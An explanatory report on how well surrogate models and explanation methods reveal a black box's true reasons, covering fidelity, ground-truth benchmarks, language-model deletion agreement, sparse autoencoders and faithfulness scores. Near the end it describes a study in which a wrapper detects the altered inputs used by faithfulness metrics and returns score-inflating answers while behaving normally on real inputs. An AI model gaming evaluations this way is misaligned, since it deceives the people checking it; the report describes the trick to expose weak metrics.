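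Suppose that a surrogate *g* leaves out some feature, and that an evaluator draws this feature independently of all the others. Take one input and redraw only that feature. The output of *g* stays the same. If the output of the black box *f* changes, *g* must disagree with it either before or after the redraw. Each of the two inputs has a probability *L*(*g*, *f*) of disagreement, so

P(the redraw changes the output of *f*) ≤ 2*L*(*g*, *f*).

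If a surrogate has 98% fidelity on such inputs, redrawing a feature that it leaves out can change the black box's output at most 4% of the time. Exchanging *f* and *g* shows that the same limit applies to the surrogate's output when the redrawn feature is one that only the surrogate uses. In the independent version of the loan example, redrawing the postcode changes the model's decision 18% of the time, so any surrogate that doesn't use postcodes must disagree with the model on at least 9% of applicants.

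The argument fails if the features are not independent. When *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, changing one but not the other produces an input outside the distribution on which fidelity was perfect.

A surrogate that disagrees with the black box on four per cent of inputs can still miss something important, such as a rule that applies to only one applicant in a thousand. Only agreement on every possible input guarantees that the two models depend on the same features in the same way, and 40 yes/no features allow about a trillion inputs. Generating test inputs by drawing each feature independently can also produce combinations that no real person could have. Even if the two models agreed on every input, they might compute their outputs differently.

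### Changing one feature at a time

Evaluators can test whether a model depends on a particular feature by changing that feature and holding everything else fixed. If the bank's staff submit the same application twice, once with a listed postcode and once without, different decisions prove that the model depends on postcodes, regardless of the surrogate's fidelity. An unchanged decision is less conclusive. If changing the default record never alters a decision, the model may not use the record, or the staff may not have tried the combination in which it matters.

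To check a model's reasons, someone has to be able to run it. ProPublica and Rudin's group had only past scores, which is largely why their dispute was so hard to settle. Northpointe says agencies using COMPAS have full access to its variables and logic, so in principle those agencies could have checked.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted flaws in clinical models and had a language model investigate the models using only queries, which it could run freely. It made a median of 12 tool calls per run. The surrogates it wrote for the models had an average R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for a human analyst's, but typically had 128 terms to the analyst's 42. Even a surrogate with an R² of 0.976 can miss a flaw that affects few of the test patients. Checking whether an audit finds planted flaws is a more direct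 test than R², since the researchers know what it should find.

### Showing several surrogates

Another remedy is to use more than one surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give entirely conflicting accounts of the same system. A user who sees both S1 and S2 at least learns that it is unsettled whether the model uses postcodes or defaults.

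Lakkaraju and Bastani let six further participants explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the rate among students who had seen the model itself. The sample is very small, and the participants could ask about race because they already suspected that it might matter. A user who had never thought of postcodes would not know to ask about them.

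*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) replaces the user's curiosity with a systematic search. For each model in some class, such as all linear models, it compares two errors:

reliance on a feature = error after swapping the feature's values between people / original error.

A reliance value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. The method then finds the lowest and highest reliance among all models in the class whose original error is below a chosen limit. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every model in the class that fits this well relies on the feature. This conclusion applies to the black box only if it belongs to the class, which is hard to know when the black box is secret.

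In the loan example, a limit of 5% disagreement allows both S1 and S2. Some good models don't use postcodes and others don't use default records, so at that limit the method supports no conclusion about either feature.

### What low fidelity proves

Low fidelity refutes a claim about outputs, because a single disagreement shows that the bank does not refuse exactly the people with a past default. It is much weaker evidence against a claim about features.

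A surrogate can have the right features in the wrong form, as "refuse unless listed postcode" does with a fidelity of 0%. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes a real case. During development, a program read the wrong entry in LIME's output, which reversed every local surrogate and made its fidelity negative. The low score was a useful warning, but the error was in the sign, not the choice of features. In the study of writing scores, small linear formulas matched the network less closely than random forests built from the same features, so their lower fidelity was not evidence that the features were wrong.

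A true explanation can also score badly because it is partial. If the bank's model also refused loans above a million, and 300 of the 900 applicants from other postcodes asked for more than that, S2's fidelity would fall to 70%. A listed postcode would still be enough for a refusal, and it would be the reason the model refused someone who lived in one and wanted a small loan.

Dembinsky and colleagues mention a fairer score for a single rule: its precision, the share of inputs covered by the rule for which the black box gives the same verdict as the rule. The postcode rule has a precision of 100% in both versions of the bank's model, and S1's rule has 80% in the original one. Precision still measures only whether outputs match, so a rule can reach 100% even if it includes a condition that makes no difference, as "Refuse if listed postcode and past default" does.

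Imperfect fidelity does prove something about reasons when no surrogate built from a given set of features could do better. A black box that always gives the same output for the same input and uses only those features is itself a function of them, so if no function of those features matches it perfectly, it must use something else. The bank granted loans to 20 past defaulters and refused the other 80, so no rule about default records alone can fit its decisions. S1 gets only 4% of cases wrong, but those errors prove that the model uses information S1 leaves out.

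Rudin, Wang and Coker found that age and criminal history explained COMPAS scores only to a limited extent. They inferred that other inputs, perhaps survey answers about work and education, must play a large role. Northpointe objected that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the scores, so part of the misfit may have come from their data rather than from other inputs.

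## What was found when the true reasons could be checked

When features are correlated, a surrogate can match a black box closely and still give false reasons. To measure how often this happens, researchers need models whose reasons they already know. They can, for example, take a transparent model, give an explanation method only the model's inputs and outputs, and compare the explanation with the model's actual rule or formula. An online catalogue by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists twelve publications that do this. The transparent models they use include linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with hand-set weights.

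### Transparent models treated as black boxes

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth*, built a generator called SENECA that produces artificial classifiers together with the correct explanations of their decisions. Some of these classifiers consist of rules, and the true explanation of a decision is the rule that led to it. Others are formulas, which may contain terms such as sines and cosines. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes how SENECA works out the true importance of each feature in a formula:

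1. Find the point closest to the explained input on the boundary between "yes" and "no".
2. Calculate how steeply the formula rises or falls with each feature at that point. These slopes are the true importances.

An explanation is correct here if it credits the features that the classifier's output depends on close to the decision being explained. If a classifier answers "yes" when *x*₁² + *x*₂² is above 4, its boundary is a circle of radius 2. For the input (3, 0), the nearest boundary point is (2, 0), where the slope is 4 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, so an explanation should credit only *x*₁. For the input (0, 3), it should credit only *x*₂.

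Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, takes Guidotti's experiments as evidence that a focus on high fidelity can mislead. Rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew. Weight-based methods overlooked some relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Stefanowski concludes that good scores on the usual metrics do not always mean that an explanation is correct or useful, and recommends using several together. Stefanowski attributes part of the problem to a shortage of data sets with precise annotations of the explanations a method should find.

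Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, repeated the test with ILLUME, a newer method of their own. It rewrites each input as a few weighted sums of its features, then fits one decision tree or one linear formula to the black box's outputs. For each number of features, they generated five classifiers made of rules and five made of formulas, and explained 2,048 decisions of each. No classifier used more than 16 features, so at least 16 features were unused in the second-largest test and at least 48 in the largest.

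They graded weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the stated weights are proportional to the true ones and averages 0 for random weights with random signs. They graded rules by comparing thresholds. Each threshold scores 1/(1 + gap²), where the gap is the distance between the stated and true values, or 0 if it appears in only the stated rule or only the true one.

| Features (idle ones) | ILLUME rules: correctness | ILLUME rules: fidelity | ILLUME weights: correctness | ILLUME weights: fidelity | LIME: correctness | SHAP: correctness |
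|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0) | 0.53 | 72% | 0.59 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 8 (0) | 0.34 | 74% | 0.48 | 80% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 16 (0) | 0.24 | 73% | 0.18 | 79% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 32 (16) | 0.20 | 72% | 0.13 | 78% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 64 (48) | 0.17 | 70% | 0.08 | 73% | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The correctness of ILLUME's rules fell by two thirds between 4 and 64 features, while their fidelity stayed between 70% and 74%. The fidelity and correctness of ILLUME's weights both fell, but at very different rates. Between 8 and 16 features, fidelity dropped by about one percentage point and correctness by more than half, so someone who saw only the fidelity figures would have had no reason to suspect the drop in correctness.

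Fidelity at the explained input was even less informative. Whenever ILLUME's surrogate disagreed with the black box on an input, the program used the explanation of a similar input on which they agreed, so every ILLUME explanation in the table comes from an input where the two matched. Piaggesi and colleagues did not do this for LIME and SHAP, because they assumed that these methods already fit the black box as closely as possible at the explained input. That assumes too much of LIME, whose formula only has to fit a weighted average of the surrounding points.

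Rules lose points both for missing relevant features and for naming the right features with badly placed thresholds, and the score does not separate the two faults. A correctness of 0.17 therefore does not mean that the rules missed 83% of the relevant features. None of the rules had high fidelity, so the test does not show how often a surrogate with 95% fidelity would be wrong.

### Which model the true reasons belong to

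A researcher can also use one of SENECA's formulas to label inputs, train a neural network on them, and grade explanations of the network against the formula. But the network may not have learned the formula, so a bad grade may come from an error in the network rather than in the explanation. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem.

In another benchmark, the designers generated clusters of points on a plane and declared in advance which feature mattered for each cluster. They said horizontal position was irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network used it to separate that cluster from its nearest neighbours. An explanation that correctly reported this would have received a lower score.

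According to DFKI's catalogue, tests with artificial data rest on the assumption that an accurate model has learned the intended reasons. The same inference from outputs to reasons fails for S1. Some researchers grade explanations only for inputs on which the model is right and confident, but that helps only with models that have learned badly. Piaggesi and colleagues avoided the problem by explaining SENECA's own classifiers instead of training new ones.

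### Slopes and contributions

SHAP did very badly in the table above but extremely well in a test from *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023). The two tests define the truth differently.

SENECA's true importance is a slope, which describes how the output changes when a feature changes a little. SHAP reports contributions, meaning how far a feature's present value moves the output away from the average. For the formula 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, with both features averaging 0, and the input (0, 3), the slopes are 2 and −1. The contributions are 0 and −3, since *x*₁ has its average value. Both answers are right, but their cosine similarity is only 0.45. For the input (−1, 0), the contributions are −2 and 0, and the similarity is −0.89. A method that calculated every contribution perfectly could therefore get a very low score for correctness.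 Akhavan Rahnama prefers contributions as the standard for explaining single decisions, because the slopes of a linear model are the same for every input.

Carmichael and Scheirer used contributions. Their black boxes are sums of separate terms,

*F*(*x*) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*_m,

in which each term depends on one feature or on a few features jointly. The true contribution of a feature with a term to itself is the value of that term. If two features share a term, nobody can say how much of it belongs to each, so Carmichael and Scheirer added up what the explanation assigned to the pair and compared the total with the term.

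They first generated 2,000 artificial formulas and tried five explanation methods on them. All five got worse when the formulas had more features, more terms with several features, or more features in a term. LIME appeared to improve with more features, but only because it failed to produce explanations for many of the harder formulas and so was left out of those comparisons.

They then trained additive models on real data: house prices in Boston, COMPAS records, credit applications and small images of handwritten digits. They also measured each method's fidelity at the explained inputs, which is how well it predicted the model's output. This was possible because the contributions in an explanation add up to a prediction. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between that fidelity and correctness. It is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on both and 0 if the orders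 are unrelated.

| Data and model | LIME's error | SHAP's error | Rank correlation of fidelity and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.995 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.351 |
| COMPAS, curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Credit, curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.200 |
| Credit, neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.800 |
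| Digits, neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.410 |

The error is one minus the cosine similarity. Carmichael and Scheirer stress that a method can predict well without explaining correctly, and the correlations of 0.2 and 0.351 support this. But all seven correlations are positive, and four are at least 0.8. In these tests, methods with higher fidelity usually explained more correctly, so the results favor fidelity more than the SENECA results do. The figures for COMPAS and credit come from ranking only four methods, so swapping two methods in a ranking changes them considerably.

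SHAP succeeded in large part because of the choice of models. When a model is a sum of separate terms, a feature's Shapley value equals its own term minus that term's average. Carmichael and Scheirer added the average back before comparing, so SHAP could hardly fail except through estimation errors. Ordinary neural networks mix their features much more thoroughly, and no such simple formula gives the right answer for them. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on these easy models should not be expected to succeed on harder ones. Success on the easy models, however, is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on harder ones.

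### A case where the shorter rules were right

*What rule counts measure and what they leave out* left open whether longer rules tend to be more or less correct. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) provides one piece of evidence by comparing its own rule method with Anchors, which searches for a rule under which the black box almost always gives the same output. The researchers used artificial data with strong dependencies between the important features, and they knew which features were relevant to each decision.

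| | New method | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a rule | 2 | 10 |
| Relevant features found | 100% | 80% |
| Named features that were irrelevant | 3% | 48% |

Anchors' rules were five times as long as the other method's. About half of the features in them were irrelevant, and they still missed a fifth of the relevant ones. In this case, choosing the shorter rules would have meant choosing the better explanations. A search that aims only for agreement gains little by removing conditions on irrelevant features. However, the comparison covers only one data set, which the inventors of the winning method chose, and both methods started from the same black box and the same features.

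### Language models that agree on the answer

Researchers cannot look up the true reasons of a large language model, but they can directly measure some of what its outputs depend on and check whether another model's outputs depend on the same things. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, June 2026) does this to test whether findings about open models also hold for closed ones. Many of the most widely used language models are closed, so outsiders can send them text and read the replies but cannot inspect them. Researchers therefore study open models and hope that their findings carry over. The open model serves as the surrogate, although it is neither simple nor fitted to the closed model's outputs.

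The main test used BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. Chlenski and colleagues gave 3,270 of them to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards one answer:

*ℓ*(*x*) = log P(yes) − log P(no).

*Output agreement* between two models is the squared correlation (*r*²) between their values of *ℓ* over all the questions. It is 1 if one model's values are a straight-line function of the other's.

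They then deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt, 27,516 sentences in all, and recorded the change:

Δ*ℓ*(*x*, *i*) = *ℓ*(*x*) − *ℓ*(*x* without sentence *i*).

*Deletion agreement* is the squared correlation of these changes. It is high if the sentences that change one model's output also change the other's, in the same direction and in similar proportions. Correctness here means dependence, since Δ*ℓ* is a sentence's measured effect on a model's output.

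Over the 55 pairs of models, the median output agreement was 0.718 and the median deletion agreement was 0.451. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the deletion effects, deletion agreement was 0.175, and repeated measurements gave an upper limit of at least 0.913. The median deletion agreement is thus a little over a third of the way from the shuffled value to the upper limit. Across seven test settings, output agreement was higher than deletion agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons.

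Models can agree on the answer simply by being right, so higher output agreement does not by itself show that they agree more on the answer than on the reasons for it. Suppose two models each have a leaning of +2 when the true answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", plus random noise with a variance of 1 that is unrelated between them. If both answers are equally common, *r*² is 0.64, although the models have nothing in common except the truth. Being right does not raise agreement on deletion effects in this way, because each effect compares a model with itself on the same question.

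Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by separating the questions according to their true answer:

| BoolQ questions | Output agreement | Deletion agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears once the true answer is held fixed, and it reverses on questions that both models get right. This last comparison is biased because it keeps only the questions on which both models lean the same way, which narrows the range of *ℓ* and tends to lower its correlation. The study therefore doesn't establish that language models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. It still shows that the two kinds of agreement are different quantities, and that a high *r*² for outputs can arise largely because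 both models get the answer right.

Chlenski and colleagues also tried deleting single words instead of sentences. Output agreement was practically the same (0.719), but deletion agreement fell to 0.168. Two models may rely on the same sentence but respond differently to the words in it.

An open model can also be a good guide to a closed one in some cases that averages obscure. When one sentence strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, that sentence was also the most influential one for the closed model GPT-4o 82% of the time. The match rate would be 29% by chance, and it was 63% when the sentence was picked by word overlap. On the remaining two thirds of questions, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to identify the questions on which it was a good guide.

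Similar internal workings were also a poor guide. Language models contain attention weights, numbers that determine how much each part of the text feeds into the processing of other parts. Averaged over the network, these weights were very similar in the five open models that the researchers could inspect, with a median *r*² of 0.904. Yet one model's attention weights predicted another's deletion effects with an *r*² of only about 0.002.

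These results cover only choices between fixed answers, and deleting a sentence can leave a text unlike a model's usual input. The study also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers do not release the probabilities it needed, so its closed models are some way behind current ones. None of the models had been fitted to another, so the results are limited evidence of how an ordinary surrogate would perform.

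### Sparse autoencoders

Some researchers try to explain the internal activity of a language model instead of its outputs. At any point in its processing, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction *d* and strength *a*:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*_m*d*_m,

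where *b* is a constant and most of the strengths are zero for any given text. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. Two standard scores guide the training. *Sparsity* is the average number of features that are active at once, and *reconstruction* is how close the sum comes to *h*, often measured as the share of the variation in *h* that it accounts for. Fewer active features and better reconstruction count as improvements, much as fewer rules and higher fidelity do for a surrogate.

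The bank example shows how both scores can be perfect for the wrong features. Suppose a network represents "listed postcode" and "past default" in two separate directions. An autoencoder with these two features needs 200 activations to describe the 1,000 applicants, because 80 applicants have both and 40 have only one. A second autoencoder adds the feature "listed postcode and past default", whose direction is the sum of the other two. The 80 applicants then need only one activation each, so the total falls to 120 while reconstruction stays exact. The second autoencoder is better by the standard scores, although the network has no separate direction for the combination.

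The analogy with rule sets breaks down in several places:

- Sparsity counts the features active for one text. The whole collection may contain many thousands, so a sparse description isn't a short explanation of the model.
- Reconstruction concerns the model's internal state. If it were perfect, putting the reconstructed numbers back into the model would leave every output unchanged, on any input for which it held. A surrogate's agreement gives no such insight into the inside of a black box.
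- A rule can be read as it stands, but somebody has to work out what a feature means. Neither score tests the label.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and how useful they are for making a model forget something. Better standard scores did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tests. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, learns nested collections of features, from a small general one to larger, more detailed ones. It scored slightly worse than its rivals on the standard measures but was much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with the autoencoder's size. *SAEBench* had no list of a language model's true features to compare against, so it tested usefulness and separation instead. A good result on either could still come from features the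 model does not use.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested correctness more directly, using artificial activity built from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the true features. This is the closest parallel to Guidotti's tests, and the gap between fidelity and correctness is even wider. Whether the result holds for real language models depends on whether their features resemble the artificial ones, which nobody can yet confirm.

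On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed either the directions of the features or their pattern of activity at random:

| Test | Random version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property of the text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through its features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

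If a partly random autoencoder does about as well as a trained one on these tests, a good result is poor evidence that training has found the model's own features. The trained features may still be right, since the tests might miss real differences between the two autoencoders.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on randomly initialized networks and found that automatic interpretability ratings were similar to those for trained networks. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, which an autoencoder can detect. A feature that responds specifically to legal language, for example, may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

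## Scores that test the reasons by changing the input

Fidelity compares outputs and does not test the stated reasons. Faithfulness metrics are meant to test them. An evaluator removes or alters the inputs that an explanation names and checks whether the black box's output changes. For example, clearing a refused applicant's default record does not change the refusal, which shows that S1, the explanation that cites past defaults, is wrong.

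The bank's case is easy because the model answers yes or no and uses a single feature. With a text or an image, the evaluator has to decide what to remove, what to put in its place and how much the output must change to count. Researchers have made these choices in "several inequivalent ways" (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

### Three formulas and a three-word review

Write *s*(*x*) for the black box's support for its own output on input *x*, usually the probability of the class it predicts. An explanation may name a set *R* of inputs, such as certain words, or give every input a weight *φ*. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common scores:

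- *Sufficiency:* *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone). The evaluator keeps only the named inputs. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness:* *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*). The evaluator removes the named inputs. Higher is better.
- *Infidelity:* E[(*φ*·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²]. Here *I* is a random change to the input, and *φ*·*I* is the drop in support that the weights predict for it. The score is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

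Suppose a classifier reads the review "Great, never boring" and rates it positive with a probability of 0.95. Removing words gives these results:

| Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| great, never, boring | 0.95 |
| never, boring | 0.80 |
| great, boring | 0.50 |
| great, never | 0.85 |
| great | 0.90 |
| never | 0.40 |
| boring | 0.10 |

Explanation A names "great" as the reason for the rating, and explanation B names "never".

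| | A: "great" | B: "never" | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | A |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | B |

Both scores are accurate about the classifier. "Great" is nearly enough by itself for a positive rating, but the review still gets one without it because "never boring" is also praise. Removing "never" leaves "boring", which is a criticism of the film.

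Infidelity can be computed only for explanations that assign weights. Suppose explanation A gives "great", "never" and "boring" the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and explanation B gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. If the random change removes one word, infidelity is 0.048 for A and 0.002 for B, so B scores better. If it removes two words, with the same formula, classifier and explanations, infidelity is 0.043 for A and 0.109 for B, so A scores better.

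Another difference between the scores is that only comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the words. A classifier that returned 0.95 for every text would have perfect sufficiency for any word, although its output would depend on nothing in the text. A comprehensiveness score of zero, however, is as inconclusive as any unchanged decision.

### How far the scores can disagree

Shanklin and colleagues call two scores *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are rank-non-equivalent. Their proof uses a model with four yes/no features and a support of 20 for the input being explained. Three explanations give the features different weights, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-weighted features as *R*.

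| Weights of the four features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation wins on each score. Removing the first feature alone takes away 12 of the 20 points, far more than removing any other, yet the explanations that win on sufficiency and comprehensiveness both leave it out of their top two features. This happens even though switching a feature on never lowers the model's support. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

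To show where the disagreements come from, Shanklin and colleagues break a score into three parts: the changed inputs it compares with the original, the model response that counts as favourable, and the way it combines the results. They rewrite eight published scores in this form.

| Score | Changed inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | support moves as far as the weights predict | average |
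| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | support drops more for sets with more weight | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | support falls | one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top features altered, in growing sets | support falls early | average |
| PGI (prediction gap, important features) | top features randomly altered | output moves a lot, up or down | average |
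| Sufficiency | all but the named features removed | support stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion curve | top features restored to a blurred image, in growing sets | support rises early | average |
| PGU (prediction gap, unimportant features) | the other features randomly altered | output hardly moves | average |

### Is faithfulness an unfinished definition?

Shanklin and colleagues think these eight scores disagree because it isn't settled what an explanation claims. In their view, everyone involved agrees that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but naming "great" as the reason for a rating could mean that the rating depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce it. Once someone fixes the claim, whether it is true has a definite answer. They therefore don't attribute the disagreement to rival ideas of faithfulness or to imperfect measurement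 of one quantity. An evaluator should ask which claim suits the explanation's purpose instead of looking for the one true score.

This is persuasive for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test different claims. It also means that anyone who wants to know what an output depends on can already rule out sufficiency as the test. The argument for a shared idea of accuracy is weaker, because the three-part scheme only admits scores that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and changed inputs. People who think a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation disagree more deeply, and the scheme leaves out their view.

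Shanklin and colleagues try out their approach on American notices of loan refusal, which must give the actual reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model approves.
3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's, one after another, in every possible order. Average the effect of each factor on the model's log-odds of default (a rescaled probability).
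4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The choice of reference determines what the notice compares the applicant with. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile that only just qualifies. Such a profile suits a notice that has to explain why the lender refused rather than approved, and that should show applicants where they fell short. It also matches one of the regulation's examples, which compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference.

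Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Correcting both would lower the log-odds by 5.5, whereas correcting credit use and late payments would lower them by 7. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case, but two factors that are each enough to trigger the same penalty would both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues find no rule in the law or its purposes that settles how to treat such factors.

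### Or are the scores simply unreliable?

An older and harsher reading is that some of these scores do not measure anything well. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using methods from psychological testing. They trained one network on small photographs and used four methods to make heat maps of the pixels that influenced its output. As a control, they added an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network. Then they scored the maps for 10,000 images.

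A reliable score should rank the methods in much the same order from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Some of this disagreement may be accurate, since a method may really explain some images better than others. A more serious problem is that deleting the supposedly most relevant pixels first and deleting the least relevant first gave opposite rankings of the methods. The edge detector scored among the best in the second test because it gives little weight to large patches of even colour, and replacing those patches with the average colour removes little that the network needs. People don't read a heat map as a claim about the replacement colour, so an unfinished definition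 doesn't explain this result well. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of replacement may sometimes be a matter of measurement.

Tomsett and colleagues warned that their findings came from one model and might not generalise. A much broader comparison appeared in October 2026. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, applied 13 explanation methods and 17 scores to four models that read documents such as receipts, forms and letters. They ranked the methods by each score and correlated the rankings:

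- *Strong agreement:* five scores, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the area over the perturbation curve.
- *Moderate agreement, about 0.5 to 0.65:* sensitivity-n, which compares the summed weights of randomly removed features with the change in output.
- *No agreement with any other faithfulness score:* infidelity and monotonicity, which checks whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change.

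The strong group includes at least one score from each of the three families in Shanklin and colleagues' scheme, which check predicted changes, dependence, and whether the named features are enough. The reversals that are possible in theory therefore seem uncommon when researchers rank whole methods over many inputs. They may still be common for single explanations, such as the one a refused applicant receives. Some of the agreement comes from the set-up, because all five scores replace the same groups of words and image patches with the same values.

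Infidelity and monotonicity could not distinguish most of the explanation methods, so they are no use for choosing among them. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and even a slight fluctuation in the output makes it 0, so nearly every method scored 0. Infidelity, which Saifullah and colleagues computed by adding noise to the input, was almost the same for 11 of the 13 methods. In the same study, three measures of how simple an explanation is correlated with one another at only 0.54 to 0.66, and a fourth hardly correlated with them at all.

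With several scores to choose from, a researcher can usually find a flattering one. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared two networks that classify brain tumours. One had extra training to keep its heat maps consistent when a scan was flipped or cropped. Its maps placed 18% of their weight on the tumour, up from 11%. The insertion score favoured the new network (0.78 against 0.73), the deletion score favoured the old one (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and a third score was a tie. The results varied by about 0.07 between groups of patients, so both differences may be chance. Akter and colleagues reported all three scores and claimed no gain in faithfulness. Scores for the written explanations of language models also disagree substantially, according to Dhaini,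 Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*

### Inputs the model was never meant to see

Deleting "never" from the review leaves "Great, boring", which few people would write. If the classifier learned from whole reviews, its output may change because the word mattered or because the text has become strange. We can't tell these two causes apart from a single drop in support. The same problem arises with images that have holes and loan applications with a blank postcode.

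These scores depend heavily on the choice of replacement. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the value used to overwrite pixels, and it calls the deletion and insertion scores unreliable in their current state. To choose a replacement, Saifullah and colleagues hid between 10% and 80% of the input at random, once with each candidate, and kept the candidate that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes the information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the replacement being unfamiliar to the model. But a replacement may also reduce accuracy less because it removes less information. For images they chose the average colour, and Tomsett and colleagues had found that painting over an edge with the average colour leaves the edge visible.

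A model's designer can exploit the strangeness of these altered inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, put a text classifier inside a wrapper that recognised whether the input was a whole text, only the explanation's words or only the remaining words. The wrapper passed whole texts to the classifier unchanged, but for the fragments it returned whichever answer most improved the explanation's score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of one method rose from 0.18 to 0.89 while predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored higher than real explanation methods did without it. The trick requires control over the model, so it doesn't affect an outsider's comparison of two explanations of one fixed black box, but it does undermine rankings that let developers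 submit a model together with its explanations.

Later work has pulled in two directions. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) accepts the insertion and deletion curves as the goal and searches for explanations that do well on them, although it grades the results with two kinds of replacement because the curves are sensitive to that choice. Others try to make the changed inputs less strange. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several such repairs, some of which predate the wrapper:

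- *ROAR* removes the named features from the training data and trains a new model. If accuracy falls sharply, the features carried information. However, as Hsia and colleagues object, the new model is not the one that needed explaining.
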